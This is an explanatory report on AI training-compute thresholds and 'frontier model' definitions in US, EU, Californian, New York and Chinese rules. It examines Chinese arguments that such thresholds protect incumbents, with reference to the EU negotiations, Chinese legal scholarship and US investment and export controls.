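# Chinese readings of AI compute thresholds and "frontier model" definitions as protecting incumbents

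## What a compute threshold measures and whom it can favour

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law treats an AI model differently. The model's developer may have to report to a government, test the model for dangers or apply for a licence before exporting it. The United States set the first such threshold in October 2023, at 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the European Union set one at 10^25 in 2024. American lawmakers usually call models above their threshold "frontier models", a phrase that ordinarily means the most capable models of the day.

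Chinese scholars, officials, lawyers and commentators have been interpreting AI compute thresholds since 2023. Some suspect that the thresholds help preserve an American lead, though few say outright that they protect incumbents, meaning the companies or countries already ahead when a rule is written. In October 2026 China proposed a 10^26 threshold of its own. How fair the suspicion is depends partly on what the thresholds measure and what protecting incumbents would look like in practice.

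### Counting operations

An AI model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer runs huge amounts of text or other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that it predicts the data better. All of this is multiplication and addition, mostly of numbers stored in "floating-point" form. Each such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run.

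Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the speed of the computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article in favour of thresholds, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). At that rate, a thousand of them would need about a year to reach the European threshold and ten years to reach the American one.

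Developers rarely count the operations directly. For language models the usual approximation is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or fragment of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The six has a simple origin. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which adds four.

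Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the European threshold and well under half the American one.

The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, which matters a good deal for Chinese models. Llama 3.1 is a dense model, so it uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. The Chinese model Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion parameters in total, with 95 billion active at a time. If it had been trained on as many tokens as Llama, an assumption made purely for illustration, the formula would give 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European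 line. A dense model with 2.4 trillion parameters trained on the same number of tokens would reach 2.2 × 10^26, more than double the American line.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, concludes that training FLOP undercounts the power of such models and that labs short of chips often choose this design. Part of the gap in FLOP reflects a real difference in capability, since a dense model of the same size would probably be better. But developers adopt the design because the computation it saves far outweighs the quality it loses, and a law that counts only operations doesn't account for this tradeoff.

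### Why regulators chose it, and only as a filter

Regulators want to know whether a model could do serious harm, but nobody can measure that before the model exists, and measuring it afterwards is slow and contested. Compute is easier to measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company renting out the chips can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Compute is also relevant because researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors, and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable.

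Heim and Koessler also argue that because compute is expensive, a high threshold applies to the richest developers and exempts small ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise lists as an advantage that thresholds need not burden small companies, universities or individual researchers. These proponents therefore recommended compute thresholds partly as a way to spare newcomers, which bears directly on the Chinese suspicion that thresholds protect incumbents.

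Training compute is an imperfect guide to danger, though. Prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises, but particular abilities can arrive in jumps. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and then scores rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Whether an ability leads to harm also depends on who uses the model and for what. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would use it as an "initial filter": a developer whose model crosses the threshold would notify the government and evaluate the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly advised against using training compute alone.

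A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If that pace held from October 2023 to October 2026, there would be four doublings, and a result that once took 10^26 operations would take about 6 × 10^24. A model as capable as those the first American threshold was meant to cover could then fall below even the European one.

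There are also quicker ways to stay under a compute threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model and gets much of its ability with a fraction of the computation. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the American firm Cravath, give this in *Beyond FLOPs* as one of the main reasons why models trained with less compute can carry similar risks to models trained with more. A newcomer can also start from an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters ("weights") for anyone to download, though often without the training data (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Adjusting those weights with a little extra training ("fine-tuning") typically takes less than one percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).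 Most of the leading Chinese developers publish their weights.

Laws also differ on which operations to include. The EU counts everything a developer does to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only the large initial run, partly because later training added so little, usually about one percent and 14 percent in the largest case they cited. That argument has weakened since 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the growing relative importance of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, and of computation at the time of use, when the model works longer on each answer. Counts of training operations don't include computation at the time of use.

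Sara Hooker, a computer scientist and the best-known critic of these rules, called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited role a threshold is meant to play. Their reply is effective against her strongest conclusion, since an easily applied filter can be useful even if it misses some cases, but it is a weaker defence of a law that attaches heavy consequences to the number itself. Researchers still disagreed in late 2025, when *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that some favour well-made compute thresholds, some reject them, and some accept them only in combination with other measures.

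### Other ways to define "frontier"

The obvious alternative to a compute threshold is one based on capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares the regulators' approach with the internal safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all tie stronger precautions to what a model can do. Capability is closer than compute to what people care about, but measuring it requires a finished or nearly finished model, and somebody has to choose the tests.

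A law can also set a threshold by cost. New York's frontier-AI law, in the version the governor first signed in December 2025, required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing costs. It also covered distilled copies of such models if the copying cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). The final text, which Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises, instead follows California. It defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations and places extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had judged tests of developer size generally undesirable, which is understandable because a small company can build a dangerous model. California's legislators still adopted one a few months later, but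 only in addition to the compute threshold.

A law can also use a model's rank to decide whether to cover it. China's draft of October 2026 would cover a model that reaches 10^26 operations, has two trillion parameters, or is at a "world-leading level", which ChinaTalk explains as ranking in the global top ten. The draft does not name a ranking body, and existing ranking bodies often disagree.

The choice between these definitions changes which models count as frontier. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a May 2026 memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) defined frontier models as the state of the art and named seven. Five were American, one came from the French company Mistral, and one was DeepSeek V4, from China. ChinaTalk reports that, as of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was estimated to have crossed 10^26 FLOP, and the largest was estimated at around 2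 × 10^25. So DeepSeek V4 was a frontier model by Sexton's definition but, on those estimates, not under California or New York law.

The table gives the thresholds that matter for the Chinese debate. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 and postponed several deadlines, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for the largest models continue as planned. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) describes the US Treasury's October 2026 proposal to drop all compute thresholds from its restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology companies. For the Chinese draft, Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a client note from a Beijing law firm, distinguishes the rules still under consultation from the registration duty that already applies.

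| Rule and year | Line (training FLOP) | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Presumption of "systemic risk", with testing and reporting duties | In force; these duties began in August 2025 | Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn; National Law Review |
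| US outbound investment rule (2024) | 10^25 for a ban (10^24 for biological models); 10^23 for notification | Limits on US investment in Chinese AI companies | In force since January 2025; replacement open for comment until 7 December | Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn; Holland & Knight |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | 10^26 | Export controls on the weights of closed models | The US government rescinded it in May 2025 | ChinaTalk |
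| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Safety and transparency duties, heavier above $500 million revenue | In force since January 2026 | Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | 10^26 | Much the same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Mondaq |
| China's draft export catalogue (October 2026) | 10^26, or two trillion parameters, or world-leading level | Licences for exporting core model technology | Draft; interim registration since 16 October | Jincheng Tongda & Neal |

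### Three ways a threshold can favour incumbents

The complaint that a threshold protects incumbents can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence. A rule can also help incumbents even if the people who wrote it had only safety in mind, so showing that it helps them does not prove that it was meant to.

Compliance burdens newcomers more than market leaders because much of its cost is fixed. A company has to hire people to evaluate models, write safety documents and report incidents, and these costs do not shrink in proportion to revenue. An expense that is minor for a market leader might bankrupt a challenger. This is the classic economic argument that regulation entrenches big firms.

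The objection that thresholds protect incumbents applies only if the challengers are above the line. A threshold that only the largest developers cross burdens the leaders and exempts their rivals. On the October 2026 estimates, every Chinese model is below the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws, while the largest Chinese models are above the EU's 10^25. The objection therefore has some force against the European rule and very little against the two American state laws. *Beyond FLOPs* also raises the possibility that thresholds push developers towards designs that need less computation. That would favour laboratories that have already had to learn to make such designs because they are short of chips.

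A threshold that burdens only the leading developers when it is adopted can cover many of their followers a few years later if nobody updates it. Heim and Koessler point out that less wealthy developers can reach a fixed threshold as computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve, and they give this as a reason to raise it. Better algorithms are also a reason to lower it, because dangerous abilities then need less compute. Sexton, drawing on figures from the research group Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025 and only a handful had passed 10^26. The projection for 2030 is 357 models above 10^25 and 239 above 10^26.

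The label "frontier" also confers status. Governments want to test frontier models and consult their developers, whose existing practices tend to become the standard for everyone else. If compute defines the frontier, qualifying depends on access to chips, and China has fewer of them than the United States. Ranking models by capability would include Chinese developers that a threshold of 10^26 operations excludes.

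This second concern is in tension with the first, because a company below the threshold avoids the duties but also lacks frontier status. A critic who says that a single threshold both overburdens Chinese developers and denies them that status must be referring to different developers or conflating two thresholds.

A compute threshold can be used to deny money, chips or models to developers who are behind. The American investment rule bars American investors from funding a Chinese company whose own model takes more than 10^25 operations to train. The AI Diffusion Framework required a licence to export the weights of leading developers' models above 10^26 operations. Neither restriction depends on compliance costs, so a Chinese developer could not avoid either by hiring more safety staff.

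Some proposals would combine restrictions on chip access with safety duties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that access to the latest generation of AI chips could depend on participation in a regulatory scheme built on compute thresholds. The stated aim is to give governments confidence that nobody is secretly training a dangerous model. But whoever controlled the chips, at present mainly the United States and its allies, would also have a large say in the terms of entry.

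Denial is the most direct of the three forms of advantage, but it does not need a compute threshold. The Treasury's October 2026 proposal would bar covered American investment in companies within the rule's reach, most of them Chinese, if they develop an AI system of any size. This would be stricter on small Chinese start-ups than the old threshold was. The Treasury's stated reason is that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models", which is close to what critics of compute thresholds had been arguing for years.

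## 2023 to 2024: the first thresholds and their Chinese readings

Some of the earliest calls for a compute threshold came from companies it would cover. On 22 May 2023, Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a threshold of capability "(or resources like compute)" as a starting point for governing AI far beyond human ability. Three days later, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today" for deciding which models to regulate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites both, along with academic proposals that all came later.

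A company that asks to be regulated may want safety, a good reputation, rules that its rivals cannot afford to follow, or a narrow rule in place of a broad one. We cannot tell which from the request alone, but the record of the European negotiations gives some clues.

### Who defined "frontier"

The leading companies also gave the word "frontier" its regulatory meaning. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, and defined frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this covers only models that do not exist yet. The Forum admitted only organisations that develop and deploy frontier models as it defined them, so the founders decided who qualified for membership.

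Earlier that month a group of researchers, some of them employed by the same companies, had published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They defined frontier AI as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Compute was only one of the ways they suggested to identify such models.

The British government adopted the term "frontier" for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit's declaration applies it to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". China signed the declaration, as did the United States and the EU, and so accepted the term early, but with a definition based on capability and no compute threshold.

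### The American reporting duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the summit opened. Section 4.2 required companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations to report to the federal government. They had to describe the training and how they protected it against theft, say who held the model's weights, and share the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The Commerce Department could revise the figure.

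The order did not require a licence or stop anyone from training. It also covered no model known at the time. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the American threshold. The duty would first apply to the next generation of models, and the companies most likely to build those were already leading.

Smaller rivals had nothing to file, so the reporting duty seems unlikely to have protected the leaders through compliance costs. The duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

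The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters of 10^20 operations per second. Chinese texts of the period sometimes mistakenly treat 10^25 and 10^26 as speeds too, translating FLOP as "floating-point operations per second". A speed of 10^25 operations per second would require about 32 billion of the A100 chips described earlier.

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, attaches more obligations to its compute threshold than the American order did. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

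The developer can rebut the presumption. Under Article 52, it has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission disagrees, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Under Annex XIII, it considers compute, the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and its results on capability tests. It also considers the model's reach, including the number of registered users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can amend the threshold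 and the criteria without a new law, and its later guidelines filled in many details.

On paper, the European rule answers several of the standard objections to compute thresholds. It can cover an efficient but dangerous model and exempt a large but harmless one. The reach criteria favour newcomers, if they favour anyone, because a company with few European customers does not meet them. It is less clear how much this helps small developers in practice, since rebutting the presumption takes lawyers and test results, and large companies have more of both.

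When the negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, the Commission said the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Gemini, both American models. Google had announced Gemini that same week.

### A Peking University thesis on the making of the line

The most detailed Chinese account of how Europe arrived at this number is an undergraduate thesis, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, by Wang Zijian (2025) of Peking University's School of International Studies. It reconstructs the negotiations over the AI Act from June 2022 to December 2023, using successive drafts, company position papers, lobbying records and press reports. The thesis is careful, and its supervisor gave it 95 out of 100, but it has no official standing.

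Wang set out to explain why European legislators resisted heavy lobbying by American companies for a year, then in the last six months gave up much of what they had defended.

The Act met real resistance. In March 2023 members of the European Parliament registered 67 lobbying meetings about it, the most in any month. In May Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he took this back two days later. In June the Parliament adopted a position stricter than anything before it. Every developer of a "foundation model", a large model that others can adapt to many tasks, would have to test it, document it and account for its training data. The Parliament refused to exempt open-source models, and its text contained no compute threshold.

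After that, Wang finds, most American companies stopped disputing whether to regulate such models and began to discuss where the duties should start. Two of the biggest incumbents disagreed about compute thresholds, which are supposed to protect incumbents. On 13 October Microsoft recommended a FLOP threshold to separate ordinary foundation models from "advanced" ones, which would face stricter duties. Google objected that the field was too young for tiers and thresholds, and that the proposed measures might be poor indicators of risk.

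Two European start-ups had meanwhile entered the debate, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral was founded only in April 2023, but its leaders dined with President Macron, and one of its shareholders, the former French digital affairs minister Cédric O, handled its public relations. Aleph Alpha met members of the German government at least 12 times between June and November, including one meeting with the chancellor. Both companies wanted the law to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying models largely unregulated.

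On 9 November France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models and proposed voluntary codes of conduct instead, which put the whole Act in danger. On 20 November a compromise text included a threshold of 10^26 operations for "high-impact" models. The negotiators lowered it to 10^25 in the final round of talks, which began on 7 December, and reached a deal on 9 December.

Wang treats the threshold as a concession to industry: it was so high that it exempted every model except GPT-4. Measured against the Parliament's position in June, that is right, since duties meant for all foundation models now applied to one or two. But Wang also describes the move from 10^26 to 10^25 as a deepening of the compromise, and there the thesis goes wrong. Lowering the line made the rule stricter. At 10^26 it would have covered nothing on the market, while at 10^25 it covered the best-known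 model in the world. (Wang also takes FLOP for a speed. The argument survives this, because it depends on which models were above the line and not on the unit.)

The thesis tests three explanations for why the start-ups succeeded where the American giants had failed. The best supported is that the start-ups had privileged access to their own governments. The evidence does not support the second, that their message was different, because the American companies and the European start-ups both warned that strict rules would hurt European competitiveness, and both made threats. The third is that the start-ups were more credible, because officials distrusted the American companies as would-be monopolists, whereas Mistral and Aleph Alpha stood for European "technological sovereignty". Wang finds this plausible but concedes that the evidence is indirect and that many of the relevant documents are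 not public.

The conclusion that European small firms had more influence than the multinationals is open to further doubt because the two groups wanted many of the same things. Microsoft asked for a FLOP threshold in October, and one appeared in the compromise text less than six weeks later, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the large companies failed to get their main demands into the law. Wang even writes at one point that the start-ups and the multinationals pressed the governments together. Negotiators were also short of time, since Spain, which chaired the governments' side of the talks, would hand over at the end of December, and European elections were due in June 2024. They might have accepted a compromise whoever was lobbying them.

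The thesis is more persuasive about whom the line protected. The line protected Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which were below it, and burdened OpenAI, which was above it. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that thresholds shield American incumbents. By Wang's count, every Chinese model of the time was also exempt, though Wang does not draw that conclusion.

The thesis does include this complaint, but it comes from Arthur Mensch, the French chief executive of Mistral. In November 2023, before the threshold was in the text, he attacked the rules under discussion. He wanted rules that gave no unfair advantage to existing companies, none of which, he added, were European. Mistral later ended up on the favourable side of the threshold.

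Wang's introduction describes American technology companies as holding a "hegemony" over how people discuss AI governance, built on their algorithms, data and accumulated computing power. Wang says they use this position to argue for light regulation or self-regulation, but does not present compute thresholds as one of their tools.

### What Chinese legal scholars criticised instead

Two law articles from 2024 come closer to alleging protectionism, but neither mentions a compute threshold. Both appeared in *Deutschland-Studien* (德国研究), a Chinese journal of German and European studies.

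The sharper of the two is *人工智能立法* ("AI legislation") by Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), a professor and an assistant researcher at Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications. They argue that Europe regulates strictly because its technology industry has fallen behind, and that it uses the law to restrain foreign technology giants and build a "moat" (护城河) for its own companies. They also see a protectionist tendency in the Act's reach beyond Europe's borders, since its high standards and penalties apply to any company that wants to sell there.

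This is a claim about intentions, and it rests mainly on Europe's weak position in the industry. It also concerns the Act as a whole, especially its sorting of AI uses into four levels of risk. On this reading, the beneficiaries are European companies, which are the challengers in this industry. That agrees with Wang's finding about the general-purpose rules, although Wang reached it in a different way.

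Su Kezhen and Shen Wei (2024), a doctoral student and a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, ask in *欧盟人工智能治理方案会产生"布鲁塞尔效应"吗？* whether the Act will have a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread abroad because global companies find it easier to follow one strict standard everywhere. They summarise both the Act and Biden's executive order, but mention neither the Act's 10^25 threshold nor the order's 10^26. For general-purpose models they rely largely on drafts from 2022, which had no threshold, so their omission of the European number is weak evidence of what they thought of it, though their omission of the American one is harder to explain. They present the order under general headings such as safety, innovation and national defence, and count it, together with the Bletchley declaration, as a sign of growing international agreement.

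They do describe how regulation can entrench large companies. They report that in the six months after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, small European firms had trouble raising money while large ones gained a compliance advantage. They warn that such costs could also limit the AI Act's influence abroad. According to Wang's survey of the literature, two other Chinese scholars, Wu Tong and Liu Hongsong, argued in 2024 that excessive regulation under the Act would make it harder for start-ups to enter the market. All these scholars expect the harm to fall on small companies in general, and none singles out Chinese ones.

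The two articles differ most on China's own position. Xu and Zhang think China is still catching up with the United States, and conclude that strict rules on the European model would hold it back. Su and Shen think China has a lead in AI development, which it should use to write strict and sensible standards of its own and achieve a Chinese Brussels effect. Anyone who takes the second view has little reason to object in principle to rules that favour whoever is ahead, and any objection would be to somebody else writing them.

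Xu and Zhang also criticise fixed risk categories, because the danger of a system depends on where people use it and changes as the technology matures. The same reasoning would count against a threshold set at a fixed number of operations, but they do not make that argument. In fact, they recommend safety standards that become stricter as models become more capable, and a compute threshold is a crude way to apply such standards.

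### California's bill in Chinese coverage

The number 10^26 became widely known through a California bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill at first covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The version that the legislature passed added a second condition, a computing cost of more than $100 million. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that this version also covered altered versions of such models if the changes took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill therefore didn't cover a start-up that spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's large model.

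Silicon Valley investors nevertheless attacked it on behalf of start-ups. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. He also said the rule falsely assumed that only a few large companies would ever build the most capable models and that they could easily meet whatever demands the government made. Wiener, who regarded the number as provisional, replied that the threshold was a clear way to exempt models that, on present evidence, could not cause severe harm.

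A Chinese-language report from September 2024, when the bill was awaiting the governor's decision, set out Horowitz's objections and Wiener's answer. It also quoted a warning from Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face that the measure was going out of date because developers were already doing more with smaller models. The report noted that no publicly available model had reached California's threshold, which it gave in operations per second. It quoted no Chinese expert and did not suggest that the rule was aimed at China or helped the United States stay ahead of it. In its account, the incumbents were large American companies, and the companies that might be harmed were small American ones.

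Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

### Scale in a Chinese draft law

By then, a group of Chinese legal scholars had already included compute in their own draft of a national AI law, published in March 2024. The draft reserves its strictest rules for "critical AI" (关键人工智能). Article 50 places several kinds of system in this class, including AI used in critical information infrastructure. Its third item, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* quotes in translation, adds foundation models whose computing power, number of parameters or extent of use has reached "a certain level".

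These scholars, at least, borrowed the idea of a compute criterion but did not copy the American version. They named no figure and listed compute alongside two other measures of size. Their criteria look more like Annex XIII, which also combines compute with parameters and numbers of users. It is uncertain whether they drew on it, although the European text was public by the time their draft appeared. The burden would have fallen on China's own market leaders, the developers with the largest or most widely used models.

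The model AI law from a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, instead used a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a permit.

Neither text was a government bill. The State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but as Xu and Zhang point out, the national legislature left it out of the five-year programme it published in September 2023. Writers outside China sometimes overstated the significance of Article 50. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* fairly cites it as a sign that China "may be considering similar measures", but the September 2024 report on SB 1047 said that the Chinese government was considering measuring computing power to decide which AI systems needed safeguards. Article 50 shows only that some law professors had suggested doing so.

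## 2024 to early 2025: US rules that turned compute thresholds on China

The American and European compute thresholds of 2023 imposed duties on whoever crossed them. During 2024, the US government also began using compute thresholds to decide what money, computing services and models Chinese developers could get from Americans. These rules provide the strongest textual support for the "American advantage" reading. The Treasury wrote that it had considered how many Chinese models each threshold would cover, and the Commerce Department wrote that national security required American technological leadership.

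The earliest attempt came from the executive order that created the American reporting duty. The order also told the Commerce Department to find out when foreigners used American cloud services to train powerful models. In January 2024 the department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report training runs that could produce a model useful for cyberattacks. It left the technical definition for later, but the order included a provisional one based on 10^26 operations and a minimum speed for the computing cluster. The proposal would have applied to Chinese and other foreign customers alike, and would not have stopped any of them from training models. The department had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

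### The outbound investment rule

In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. His order named China, together with Hong Kong and Macau, as the only "country of concern". The Treasury issued the final rule on 28 October 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. Chinese lawyers call it "Reverse CFIUS", after the American committee that screens foreign investment in the United States.

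The rule bars Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, with exceptions for publicly traded shares and some small fund investments. For systems trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold is 10^24. Below those thresholds but above 10^23, Americans may invest but must notify the Treasury. Regardless of compute, the ban also covers systems intended for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance purposes, and the notification requirement also covers systems intended for cybersecurity or for controlling robots.

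The notification threshold of 10^23 operations is low enough to cover models that were small by 2024 standards. By the approximation given earlier, a model with seven billion parameters reaches it after training on 2.4 trillion tokens. The threshold for the ban is a hundred times higher, about half the estimated compute of GPT-4.

The Treasury's draft of June 2024 had proposed alternative thresholds. Notification could start at 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25, the general ban at 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26, and the ban for biological models at 10^23 or 10^24. Several commenters asked for a general ban at 10^26, which would have matched the executive order on AI safety. In the final text, the Treasury chose the strictest option for notification, the middle one for the general ban and the more lenient one for biological models.

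It selected 10^23 "based on the current number of publicly known AI models originating from the PRC" that the rule would affect. It based the ban's thresholds partly on expert advice, the thresholds in the safety order and the likely growth of training runs. It also considered the number and origin of existing models at each level, and noted that the thresholds it chose covered a number of models from a country of concern.

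So there is direct evidence that American officials fitted these numbers to China. That is less damning than it sounds, because the rule openly targeted China, and a threshold that no Chinese model crossed would have been useless for that purpose.

The White House's *Addressing U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) presents the rule as a way to keep China from advancing in technologies "critical to their military modernization". The Treasury worried less about the money than about the benefits that come with it, such as prestige, management help and introductions to talent and other investors. It declined to exempt civilian sectors like health care or education, because the same general-purpose model can serve civilian and military users. This argument is serious, because a model that finds flaws in its owner's software can also find them in other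 people's, and an investor has little control over how it is used.

The argument is stronger at 10^25 than at 10^23, because the Treasury itself placed models just above 10^23 at the lower end of large-scale AI in size and capability. Still, at that level investors only have to notify the Treasury, which wanted the notifications mainly to learn where American capital was going.

### Products built on someone else's model

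Many Chinese AI companies build products on another developer's model instead of training a large model themselves. Chinese writers call such a product a "wrapper" (套壳). *Reverse CFIUS 制度对套壳 AI 产品的适用性分析* (Xie Shipo and Ren Zhengqi, 2025), a client note from the Beijing law firm Han Kun, is about whether the investment rule covers these companies.

Xie and Ren find that a wrapper probably counts as an "AI system", since the definition includes any application that runs wholly or partly on a model. Commenters asked the Treasury to remove that part of the definition, but it refused. However, the rule applies only to companies that "develop" a system, which for a wrapper means designing or substantively modifying the underlying model. Substantive modification includes improving the model's performance, turning it to a new purpose or removing its safeguards, but not routine maintenance. They also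 cite a Treasury official's reported view that customising, configuring or fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model is development, while simply using one is not. The rule defines none of these terms. Companies that fine-tune a model strictly for internal, non-commercial use are mostly exempt.

Counting the operations is also difficult. The Treasury wants the total for everything that went into a system, so a developer that combines several smaller models must add up their training compute, and one that transfers knowledge from one model to another must count the compute of both. Distillation, which helps developers stay under other thresholds, would not help much here. But Xie and Ren point out that the Treasury never explained whether, or when, the total for a wrapper must include the compute used to train the underlying model.

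Whether the original model's training compute counts can decide whether an investment is legal. Suppose a start-up in Beijing fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B for a commercial product. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train that model. If the fine-tuning takes one percent as much, or 3.8 × 10^23 operations, and only the fine-tuning counts, an American investor would only have to notify the Treasury. If Llama's training counts too, the investment is illegal. If the fine-tuning took only a tenth of a percent as much, the investor would have no compute-based duty when Llama's training is excluded, but would still face a ban when it is included.

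The Treasury's examples suggest that the stricter count applies. Under that count, a ten-person Chinese firm could cross the threshold with computation that an American company paid for, so the threshold no longer measures the Chinese company's resources. Xie and Ren conclude that companies need a case-by-case analysis and that neither the law nor past cases offer a clear basis for one. They do not complain that the rule could cover such a small firm.

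### What the COINS Act changed

The investment rule at first rested on a presidential order, which a later president could revoke. Congress then put the programme into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, part of the defence authorisation law that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Arnold & Porter's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime* (2025) describes the result as a broader version of the existing rule, with high-performance computing and hypersonic systems added to the list of technologies.

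The act also adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries of concern. In *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*, Steptoe expects this to have little practical effect because American sanctions already restrict business with them. China therefore remains the main target.

Congress wrote no compute threshold into the act. According to Steptoe, it left the technical parameters open, and the Treasury may add technologies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* notes that the existing regulations stayed unchanged for now, and Hogan Lovells' *New outbound investment legislation in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* says the Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to issue new ones. The Treasury's October 2026 proposal to drop the compute thresholds is therefore compatible with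 the act. The restrictions on China now have a firmer legal basis than the compute thresholds the Treasury first used to apply them to AI.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, published the AI Diffusion Framework. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also introduced the first American control on AI models. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), exporting the weights of a closed model, meaning one whose developer does not publish the weights, would require a licence if the model was trained with 10^26 operations or more, subject to exceptions. Open-weight models were exempt.

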